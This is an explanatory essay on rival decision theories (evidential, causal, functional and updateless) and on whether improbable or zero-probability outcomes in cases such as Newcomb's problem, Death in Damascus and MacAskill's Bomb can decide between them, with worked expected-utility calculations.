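# Can zero-probability worlds decide between competing decision theories?

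## What are the rival theories, and how are they tested on imagined cases?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Its rival theories agree about almost every decision people face in ordinary life, so philosophers test them on invented cases, most of which feature a being that predicts what people will choose. The philosophers then work out what a follower of each theory would do and how she would fare.

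Some of these cases are extremely improbable by their own description. In William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a person sees a live bomb in one of two boxes. If she follows functional decision theory, she takes that box and burns to death, although she could have taken the other for $100. In the story, a follower of the theory has about one chance in a trillion trillion of finding the bomb there. MacAskill takes the theory's advice in this case as strong evidence against it. Its defenders answer with the rarity defence, which holds that practically all of its followers find no bomb and keep their $100, and that bad advice in a situation they almost never meet does not refute the theory. Whether this defence works depends on the role of the probabilities in such a story, and so on the sum in which they appear.

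### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Every theory in this dispute starts from expected utility. An agent's utilities are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome (in most of the cases, dollars do the job). To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Take a lottery ticket that costs $20 and pays $100 with probability 0.3:

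- buying: 0.3 × $80 + 0.7 × (−$20) = $10
- not buying: $0

So she should buy. Each outcome in this sum is weighted by its probability, so a horrible outcome with probability 10⁻²⁴ barely changes the total unless it is astronomically bad, and an outcome with probability zero does not change it at all. The rarity defence relies on this property.

In general, for an act *a* and the states *s* that the world might be in,

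EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

where Σ means "add up over all the states" and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The trouble is in the words "supposing *a*". Buying a lottery ticket neither changes the draw nor reveals anything about it, so there the phrase needs no explanation. Elsewhere it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, quote the philosopher James Joyce to the effect that decision theories do not compete over what is valuable. They differ over the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts.

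The standpoint matters in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is clear and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice, puts the million in B if and only if she forecasts one-boxing, and leaves. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 per cent of her past forecasts were right, so her error rate, written ε, is 0.01.

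| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nobody disputes the table. Two of its entries, $0 and $1,001,000, come up only if the predictor has made a mistake.

### Three ways of supposing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act on condition of which expected utility is highest:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

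Here P(*s* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of *s* given *a*. An evidential decision theorist asks, in effect, which act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. She would be glad to learn that she had left the $1,000 behind, because agents who do so nearly always find the million. Her expected payoff is $990,000 given that she takes one box and $11,000 given that she takes both, so she takes one. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the chance of a two-box forecast only has to be higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers by more than the ratio of the prizes, which here is one in a thousand.

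Zero probabilities cause a problem for this definition even without exotic cases. Conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares exclude acts of probability zero from the comparison. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes then has only that act to evaluate, so she takes both boxes whatever the payoffs are.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe it as the standard theory among academics. One way to write it is

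EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act to *a* directly, letting the change spread to whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else as it was. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that causal theorists have other ways of spelling out the supposition, but they all give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. The predictor filled the boxes earlier, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. The chance *p* that B is full is therefore the same whichever act she performs. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

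EDT's followers leave Newcomb's problem rich, so the usual counterexample to EDT is a different case, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion of the arteries causes people to love smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer; people without it get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist refrains, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes, since refraining cannot remove a lesion. Most people agree with the causal decision theorist, and David Lewis's complaint that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news" remains influential. Ellery Eells defends EDT by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge has already noticed her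 urge to smoke and learns nothing further from acting on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the version of EDT that recommends smoking for this reason also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

They wanted a theory whose followers take one box and smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or simulated. In the notation of Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, slightly simplified, the formula is

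EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(my procedure outputs *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe illustrate the idea. Neither affects the other, yet if both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so does the other. A predictor who forecasts well by modelling how the agent thinks resembles the second calculator. When a functional decision theorist supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she also supposes that the predictor's model of her gave the same output, and therefore that box B is very probably full, so she takes one box. A lesion does not model her reasoning, so she treats the link between smoking and cancer as a mere correlation and smokes.

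This makes her answer depend on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT would then take both boxes, because her reasoning has no bearing on the colour of her eyes. MacAskill objects that most realistic ways of forecasting a choice do not involve running anything like the chooser's procedure, so FDT agrees with CDT in most Newcomb problems, even though one-boxing was supposed to be its attraction. This is awkward for anyone who came to FDT because one-boxers get rich, but less so for someone who came to it because of the calculators.

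A deeper difficulty is that FDT requires its followers to suppose something impossible. A procedure, considered as a mathematical function, necessarily has the output it has. To compare two acts, a follower of FDT must suppose that the function has a different output, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no worked-out account of how to reason from such a supposition, and call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog essay by a critic sympathetic to CDT, argues that the theory has no definite content until someone fills the gap. Defenders of FDT give little weight to a bomb with one chance in a trillion trillion, yet they cannot compare two acts without supposing something that has no chance at all. Abram Demski, a defender who commented under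 MacAskill's essay, grants that the difficulty is serious but doubts that any rival theory ultimately escapes it.

### Acts and policies

All three formulas above assign a value to an act, but much of the dispute over improbable worlds is about something else that one can evaluate.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A, which holds $1,000. An agent who sees the million and follows CDT takes both boxes, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT does the same, because once she knows that B is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless hold that the agent should take only B.

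To make sense of this, consider the problem before the agent has looked. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and the prior is the set of probabilities that describe the problem before she observes anything in it. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. Then two of the available policies come out as follows:

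- leave A if B is full, take both if B is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both whatever happens: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The policy of leaving the $1,000 has a much higher expected payoff under the prior probabilities, but under the probabilities the agent has after looking, the act of leaving it yields $1,000 less than taking it. Both calculations are correct. For an agent with the better policy, seeing the full box is a costly situation, one in which following an otherwise profitable policy makes her worse off. She meets this situation most of the time, unlike the one with the bomb.

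Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, even after learning more. Writing π for a policy and P₀ for the prior,

EU(π) = Σ P₀(*s*, supposing π) × u(π, *s*)

Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009, and Soares and Fallenstein treat choosing policies rather than acts as the first idea behind it. Its followers leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem. They also take one box in the original problem, because an agent would want to have settled on that beforehand. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) treats this as common ground and concludes that CDT's recommendation there is second-best from the earlier standpoint.

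The name "updateless" suggests that the theory's followers ignore evidence, and MacAskill's essay makes a similar objection. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado is the better choice by the prior, and that ordering it would be absurd. Demski seems right to reply that the best policy by the prior is "order whichever you turn out to like", and an agent who follows it orders hummus. Choosing the best policy by the prior therefore gives the same result here as choosing the best act after updating. The two standards differ only in special circumstances, chiefly when what the agent would do on making an observation affects how likely she is to make it, which is the situation a predictor creates.

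*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the main difference between the theories to the refusal to condition on the observation when calculating, rather than to the evaluation of whole policies, because evaluating policies while taking the observation for granted would almost never give different advice from evaluating acts. On the same analysis, FDT combines that refusal with an unusual notion of causation. Agents in Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT also choose among policies, though this makes no difference in the cases they discuss. Demski treats FDT as an umbrella term and UDT as a more precise statement of what FDT's followers want. For the transparent boxes and the bomb, FDT and UDT can be grouped together and contrasted with CDT and EDT.

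Critics of FDT and UDT rarely dispute that some policies are better to have than others, but they deny that this settles how to act. MacAskill separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person to be, and accepts that it can be wise to become someone who will later act irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares find this an odd thing for a theory of rational choice to imply, since the agents who end up with the money are those who act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to acting.

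### What a case can show

An imagined case can count against a theory in two ways, and writers on both sides switch between them. One can compare the theory's advice with a firm judgement about what it would be rational to do, as MacAskill does in the bomb case, or add up what the theory's followers win and lose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the case of the million.

Counting which agents end up richer proves little on its own, though it looks more objective. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stupid rule, always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and note that a predictor who pays people for following it would make them all rich. They conclude that a fair case may reward agents for what they choose but not for how they arrived at the choice. Even in a case that is fair by this standard, the result depends on whom we count. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*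 (2018), observes that among people who already see a million in the transparent box, those who follow CDT leave with more. Followers of FDT do better only if the count includes how likely each kind of agent is to see a million in the first place.

Judgements about what is rational have the opposite weakness, because they feel decisive to the people who hold them but don't persuade people who don't share them. Schwarz, who finds FDT's advice about blackmail insane, concedes that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

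With either method, someone must decide how much a situation matters when its probability is tiny or nil. And "nil" can mean several things.

### Four meanings of "zero-probability world"

Sometimes a probability described as zero is only very small. An agent who follows FDT has a chance of about 10⁻²⁴ of encountering the bomb. That is negligible in practice, but it still enters the expected-utility calculation, so one can ask how bad the outcome would have to be to change the decision. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* holds that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, whatever the exact probability.

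Other outcomes have a chance of exactly zero because the stipulations exclude them. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, so that ε = 0, no agent takes both boxes and finds the million. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that "there is no possible world where a two-boxer wins". The table still includes the $1,001,000 entry, however, and the causal decision theorist uses it to compare the two rows.

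A situation may also fail to arise because of what the agent would do in it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can wreck the stock market with a virus and demands $100 million from a trading program to call it off. If the program refuses, it loses at least $150 million. The researcher can predict perfectly what the program would do, and he releases the virus only when he is sure the program would pay. A program that would refuse therefore never receives the demand. For that program, the demand is an unreached situation, meaning one that has probability zero given what those involved would do. The same situation does occur if the program is one that would pay. By contrast, no change in the agent's character could produce a two-boxer with the million.

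The remaining kind of zero probability comes from learning that a possibility is false. Schwarz describes someone with a ruinous secret and a blackmailer who is extremely good at telling who will pay. This person would refuse, so he would almost certainly never have been blackmailed, but the blackmailer has misjudged him and demanded one dollar. He now knows that he has not escaped blackmail, so that possibility has probability zero for him. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", Schwarz writes, and thinks he should obviously pay the dollar. A follower of UDT refuses, because she still gives the lost possibility the weight it had in the prior. Here FDT's defenders count a world that the agent knows is not hers and its critics ignore it, whereas in the bomb case the critics insist on a world of almost no probability that the defenders discount.

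An argument about one of these four may therefore fail for another. The rarity defence relies on a possibility having a low probability, so it may not apply to one that the agent has just ruled out by looking, which may have been very likely an hour ago. A rule that tells agents to disregard whatever the stipulations exclude would not, as it stands, cover an unreached situation, because the stipulations exclude it for some agents and not for others.

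Fighting the hypothetical means rejecting or changing the stipulations of an imagined case instead of answering the question it poses. Critics of FDT accuse people of this when they dismiss the bomb as too rare to matter. Defenders make the same accusation against critics who accept the predictor's error rate as part of the story but leave it out of their calculation.

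## Does an infallible predictor rule out the outcomes on which the case for two boxes rests?

Each payoff in Newcomb's problem goes with a forecast that was right or a forecast that was wrong:

| | B is full (she forecast one box) | B is empty (she forecast both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 (forecast right) | $0 (forecast wrong) |
| Take both | $1,001,000 (forecast wrong) | $1,000 (forecast right) |

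Let *p* stand for the predictor's accuracy, so that *p* = 1 − ε, and assume that she is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. An evidential decision theorist compares the expected payoffs conditional on each act:

- B alone: *p* × $1,000,000
- both: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

Taking B alone has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × *p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. As the error rate ε approaches 0, the expected payoffs approach $1,000,000 for taking B alone and $1,000 for taking both boxes. At ε = 0, the outcomes that require a wrong prediction add nothing to either expected payoff.

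Causal decision theorists choose by a different sum, but their best-known argument for taking both boxes uses all four cells. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state that the agent's choice cannot affect. If B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking B alone pays $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking B alone pays nothing. The agent cannot change what is in B, so taking both dominates taking B alone, and she should take both.

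If the predictor is infallible, each of these comparisons includes one payoff that nobody can receive. When B is full, it is the two-boxer's $1,001,000, and when B is empty, it is the one-boxer's $0. The objector says that only two outcomes are possible, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and that the dominance argument relies on the two impossible ones.

### Why the error rate drops out of the causal sum

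Causal decision theorists reply that their case for two boxes doesn't depend on the predictor making a mistake. Let *q* be the agent's credence (her degree of belief) that B is full. In CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every *q*, and the calculation doesn't involve ε. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, calls the credence a mere placeholder here, since the agent can decide what to do without working out how likely the million is. Lu also notes that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its early formulations in 1978, recommended both boxes even when the predictor is infallible.

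So an agent can follow CDT while being certain that no mistake will occur. Suppose she is sure that she will take both boxes and therefore sure that B is empty, so *q* = 0. She values taking both at $1,000, which is what she gets. She values taking B alone at $0, because she thinks B would still be empty if she left the $1,000 behind. The reply refutes the accusation that two-boxers are hoping for an error, but the only payoff she can compare with her $1,000 is still the $0, which the story excludes.

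A related argument of Nozick's, which Boris Kment sets out in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also relies on an outcome that an infallible predictor rules out. If the agent knew what was in box B, she would take both boxes whatever it contained, so it seems that she should defer now to this better-informed version of herself. But if her better-informed self saw the million and took both boxes, an infallible predictor would have been wrong.

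One could try to block the dominance argument by sorting the payoffs according to whether the forecast is right. If it is right, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000; if it is wrong, one-boxers get $0 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Neither act now dominates, and an infallible predictor leaves only the first case, which favours one-boxing. A causal decision theorist will reject this sorting because the dominance argument needs states that the choice cannot affect, and once the contents of B are settled, the choice determines whether the forecast is right. Her reply is fair by her own standards, though it again holds the contents of B fixed while the act varies.

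### "I would have got nothing"

A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 says that if she had taken only B, she would have got nothing. Can this be true when the stipulations rule out that outcome?

That depends on what "infallible" means, which may be only that the predictor is certain to be right about the choice actually made. Someone can be certain that a punctual friend arrived on time this morning and still believe that the friend would have been late if her train had broken down. In the same way, the two-boxer can be certain that the predictor made no mistake and still believe that it would have made one if she had chosen differently. On this reading, the stipulation doesn't contradict her belief about what would have happened, because it covers only what actually happens.

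If "infallible" means that the predictor *could not* have been wrong, the remark is doubtful, because if the agent had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and B would have been full. This is called a backtracking reading, because it adjusts the past to fit the supposed act. Cian Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) repeats an example of Frank Jackson's. A person at a tenth-floor window can say "If I had jumped, I would have been killed", but he can also say that he would only have jumped if someone had put up a safety net. Each remark can be reasonable, but they cannot both be true on a single reading. Schwarz accepts that a backtracking reading may be available in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is highly reliable, but finds the other reading much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. English therefore allows both readings, so we cannot decide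 how to choose by consulting English usage.

Causal decision theorists can add that the same problem arises for every choice if determinism is true, because the past and the laws of nature then fix everything that happens. As Dorr shows, nobody could then have blinked one more time than she did unless the distant past or the laws had been different. On David Lewis's account, the world we imagine when we suppose the extra blink contains a tiny violation of our laws, whereas Dorr thinks it has a different past. Either way, supposing that someone had acted differently means supposing that some fact outside her control was different. An infallible forecast might be another such fact.

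This defence has a drawback, which appears in a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed invented and Kment discusses. An agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, makes it necessary that she does not raise her arm now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

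P is only about yesterday and the laws of nature, so she cannot affect it, and raising her arm is $9 better whether P is true or false. Yet if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she doesn't, P is true and she wins $1. The $10 and −$10 outcomes are therefore impossible, like the $1,001,000 and $0 outcomes in Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but this case needs no such predictor to rule them out.

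Ahmed and Kment both say, plausibly, that she should leave her arm down. If she raises it because she would win $10 if P were true, she is relying on a combination that she knows cannot occur. Kment concludes that the usual dominance principle is false. According to Kment, an agent should hold fixed whatever she thinks her decision does not affect, including the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. One can reject the principle and still favour taking both boxes. Spencer and Wells also call it false in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but they defend two-boxing by linking rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

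### From a tiny error rate to none

In Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, the predictor's forecast will "almost certainly" be correct, so she is not infallible. Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) later treated the perfect predictor as a topic in its own right. Accounts of Nozick's view of this limiting case differ. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, he defended taking one box in the limiting case and two boxes otherwise. Kment more cautiously cites him among philosophers who have noted that one might be tempted to make this exception. Sobel pointed out that Nozick never explicitly compared a predictor who merely makes no mistakes with one who cannot make any.

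Neither EDT nor CDT supports taking both boxes when the predictor's error rate is one in a million but only box B when it is zero. Lowering the rate to zero raises the conditional expectation of taking B alone from $999,999 to $1,000,000 and reduces that of taking both from $1,001 to $1,000, so EDT recommends B alone at both rates. CDT's margin in favour of both boxes stays at $1,000. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently, and that the inclination to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

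Kment also defends a jump, but at a different place. On this view, how the agent should evaluate her acts depends on whether she thinks the past and the laws determine her choice, not on how sure she is of the forecast. If she is certain that they do, she should evaluate her acts as EDT does. If she is certain that they don't, she should follow CDT, and if she is unsure, she should use a weighted average of the two. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in the forecast, thinks B is equally likely to be full or empty, and is certain that the earlier facts give one of the two acts a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine her choice. Then B alone is worth $500,000 and both boxes are worth $501,000. Raising that chance closer to 1 doesn't change these values as long as her choice remains undetermined. But if she is certain that the earlier facts fully determine her choice, B alone is worth $990,000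 and both boxes are worth $11,000.

Kment admits that this looks implausible, but answers that the agent's conditional beliefs jump at the same point. While she thinks both acts are open, she learns nothing from assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past and the laws, so her credence that B is full stays at 0.5. Under determinism, the same assumption implies that she will take one box, so her credence becomes 0.99. The jump therefore reflects a change in her conditional beliefs and isn't just an artifact of the arithmetic. Still, this answer probably won't satisfy someone who finds it odd that the last step should be worth almost half a million dollars.

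### Death in Damascus

The causal decision theorist reaches the same verdict in Newcomb's problem whatever she believes about box B, but in another old case her verdict depends on what she believes, and the excluded outcomes matter more to it.

A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city she would be in, and he must go to that city. She can stay in Damascus for nothing or flee to Aleppo for $1. If she and Death are in the same city, she dies. Otherwise she lives, which is worth $1,000 to her. She knows that Death is a perfect predictor.

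*Cheating Death in Damascus* follows a causal decision theorist through her deliberation. At the outset she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, and therefore 90 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus. Her choice cannot affect where he has decided to go, so she calculates:

- staying: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- fleeing: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks far better. But as she becomes inclined to flee, she grows more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and then staying looks better. To stop her going round in circles, James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have her keep revising her beliefs until her calculations no longer disturb them. If *s* is her credence that she will stay, this happens when

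$1,000 × (1 − *s*) = $1,000 × *s* − $1

so at *s* = 0.5005. Joyce says that she may then do either. Arntzenius thinks that the theory tells her what to believe at this point and is silent about what to do. If she breaks the tie in line with her credences, she pays the dollar slightly less than half the time. She dies in either case.

At the balance point, the causal decision theorist values each act at $499.50, and all of that value comes from outcomes in which Death goes to the wrong city. Without those outcomes, staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1. A functional decision theorist stays, because Death will be in whichever city her decision procedure selects, so she might as well save the dollar. Perfect prediction is not essential here. If Death were right 99 per cent of the time, staying would be worth $10 conditional on staying, and fleeing would be worth $9 conditional on fleeing, but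 the causal decision theorist would still end up valuing each act at $499.50.

Ahmed sharpened the case by adding a coin toss that Death cannot predict. For a small fee, the traveller can let the coin choose the city, which gives her an even chance of survival. If survival is worth 10 and the fee is *d*, the coin is worth 5 − *d*. Lu shows that CDT can never prefer the coin. Death is in exactly one of the two cities, so their values always add up to 10 and at least one city is worth 5 or more.

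Schwarz's *Dicing with death* defends CDT by asking what happens to a traveller who ends her deliberation undecided, so that something else has to break the tie. If Death cannot foresee how the tie will be broken, she survives half the time without paying for a coin, which is a good result for CDT. CDT runs into trouble only if Death can foresee how she breaks ties but cannot foresee the coin. Remaining undecided then means certain death, so every option looks better to her than indecision, and she cannot stay undecided. She cannot settle on the coin either, because once she is sure she will toss it, riding straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and saves the fee. CDT therefore permits nothing, and Schwarz observes that the same happens without the coin if Death foresees how she breaks ties.

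He calls this "a little awkward" but thinks that some situations may contain no rational choice. John Martin Fischer reports, in his *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, that Sobel also found no rational solution to a similar problem set in Samarra, because no choice there would survive reflection, though he did find one in Newcomb's problem. The position is consistent, but it gives little help to the traveller, who still has to choose where to spend tomorrow and could at least keep her dollar.

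### Which impossibilities should an agent imagine?

In an exchange with Soares that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017, an anonymous correspondent argued roughly that a sensible causal decision theorist would surely notice that Death cannot be dodged. The correspondent also suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent. In the Damascus problem, for instance, the traveller cannot both hold correct beliefs about where she will go and make the best response to them.

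Soares answers that "best response" presupposes CDT's way of supposing an act. On FDT's way, staying *is* the best response to the correct belief that one will stay. The traveller knows that she cannot escape, but she cannot use that knowledge under CDT, which treats Death's location as independent of her act. Soares thinks that a person who wants her to take Death's accuracy into account is arguing for FDT without realising it.

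Soares accepts that we can reason by imagining impossible things. A deterministic procedure that compares several acts will output only one of them, so it must reason about outputs it will never produce. For Soares, the question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". An agent following CDT imagines worlds in which its choice changes but the forecast does not, and he thinks these are the wrong ones when the predictor is accurate.

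Schwarz denies that CDT requires imagining anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that causal decision theorists imagine the agent's physical act changing while her decision function stays the same. When Schwarz considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing and she acts on it. The versions of CDT that Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms developed don't require holding the decision function fixed while the act changes, and he doubts that even Pearl's does.

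This is a good answer about the agent, but it leaves out the predictor. In Schwarz's situation, the agent's procedure outputs "one box", but B may still be empty because the predictor expected something else. This can happen if the predictor sometimes errs, and Schwarz made clear in a reply to a reader that the predictors in his own cases are fallible. If the predictor cannot err, the situation contradicts the story, but it is still logically possible for someone to leave the $1,000 and open an empty box.

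FDT requires more than this, since its suppositions are mathematically impossible. CDT would therefore win if theories were judged by how little impossibility they suppose. Soares instead claims that an agent whose suppositions keep the forecast matched to her choice will do better. The dispute is then over whether doing better is the right test, which is the issue behind the taunt "why ain'cha rich?".

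### A predictor who is right three times in four

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against CDT without assuming an infallible predictor. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would leave, so both boxes contain $3 if she predicted the buyer would take neither. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

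Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average. She therefore loses an average of $0.25 per purchase, when she could have lost nothing by not buying.

A causal decision theorist buys a box. The seller expected her to take one box at most, so at least one of them is full. Her credences that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. She values that box at $1.50 or more, and it costs $1. Her reasoning doesn't rely on anything that the stipulations exclude, since a quarter of buyers do pick a full box. If she makes a mistake, it is to value a box by how likely it is to be full in general instead of how likely it is to be full if she takes it. Playing rock-paper-scissors for money against a program that has learnt the player's habits has much the same structure.

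Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a Dutch book, which is a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that, the day before the sale but after filling the boxes, the seller offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer can't yet make tomorrow's choice, but she knows how she chooses, so she predicts her purchase and expects to lose 25 cents on it. She therefore pays 20 cents to cancel the sale, even though she could have refused to buy the next day at no cost.

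The causal replies to this case are the same as those to the Damascus case, but they work less well here. Letting the buyer revise her beliefs as she deliberates does not stop her from losing money. As she leans towards box 1, she suspects that it is empty and turns to box 2. When she is evenly torn between the two, each still looks worth at least $1.50. If she leans towards buying nothing, she concludes that both boxes are probably full, which makes buying look even better.

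Schwarz's point about ties is more useful here. If the seller cannot predict how an undecided buyer will pick, she finds a full box half the time and makes 50 cents on average, so CDT was right to recommend buying. She loses money on average only if the seller can also predict how she will break the tie. In that case, being undecided is worth −25 cents, every option looks better, and CDT again has no stable recommendation.

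The remaining option is to accept the verdict, which Lu thinks may be a legitimate response to many cases where acts and states are correlated without any causal link. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can defend this response by saying, with Joyce, that the one-boxers who left rich had better options than she did, and that she made the most of hers. The buyer cannot explain her loss this way, because she had the same option to refuse as anyone who walked away, and refusing pays exactly $0 whatever the seller forecast.

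## What does the Bomb case show?

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case that MacAskill calls Bomb, in which a follower of FDT dies. By comparison, a causal decision theorist who buys one of the seller's boxes loses 25 cents on average. Several details of Bomb affect what it shows.

A person must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of this person to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor's forecasts fail once in a trillion trillion times, so ε = 10⁻²⁴. The predictor also left a note saying that she had forecast Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The person reading the note is the last one in the universe.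 She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet anyone again or make another choice that someone has predicted.

Because she is alone, she lacks some reasons she might otherwise have for taking Left. She has no reputation to protect, and no future predictor will treat her better for having taken it.

CDT recommends Right, since the bomb is already in Left and nothing she does now will remove it. EDT also recommends Right, because once she knows about the bomb, taking Left is evidence only that she is about to die. FDT recommends Left, because if her procedure outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, so the predictor put no bomb there and she saves $100.

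MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, the rule requires her to choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility for this, because she faces no uncertainty. Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. This seems right, since lowering her confidence that Left contains the bomb from 100 to 99.9 per cent hardly makes Left more attractive.

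However, anyone who accepts FDT's advice about the transparent boxes has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, since the agent there can see both sums. Bomb makes the same violation much harder to accept, because the agent who takes Left dies and gets nothing in return, while the agent who leaves the $1,000 still gets $1,000,000.

### What each policy costs

To compare the boxes in dollars, let D be the dollar loss that the person would consider as bad as burning to death. We can work out D from how she treats small risks, even if she would refuse to burn for that amount. If she would pay at most $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of burning, then D is $10 million.

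Before the predictor has done anything, the expected costs of the two policies are:

- take Left: ε × D
- take Right: $100

Left is the cheaper policy if D is less than $100/ε, which is $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, Left's expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷. For Right to be cheaper, an agent would have to place an extraordinary value on her life. Anyone who would drive across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of burning to death than one in a trillion trillion.

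With the bomb in view, the costs are:

- take Left: D
- take Right: $100

Now Right is better for any D above $100. The error rate doesn't appear in this comparison at all, just as it dropped out of the causal decision theorist's sum in Newcomb's problem. It does matter to the policy, as the following figures for D = $10 million show:

| Error rate ε | Expected cost of the Left policy | Cheaper policy by the prior | Cheaper act with the bomb in view |
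|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | Left | Right |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | Left | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | neither | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | Right | Right |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Right | Right |

So FDT recommends taking the bomb only when the predictor is accurate enough. The two columns of advice differ only when the predictor is wrong less than once in 100,000 predictions. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends paying the $100.

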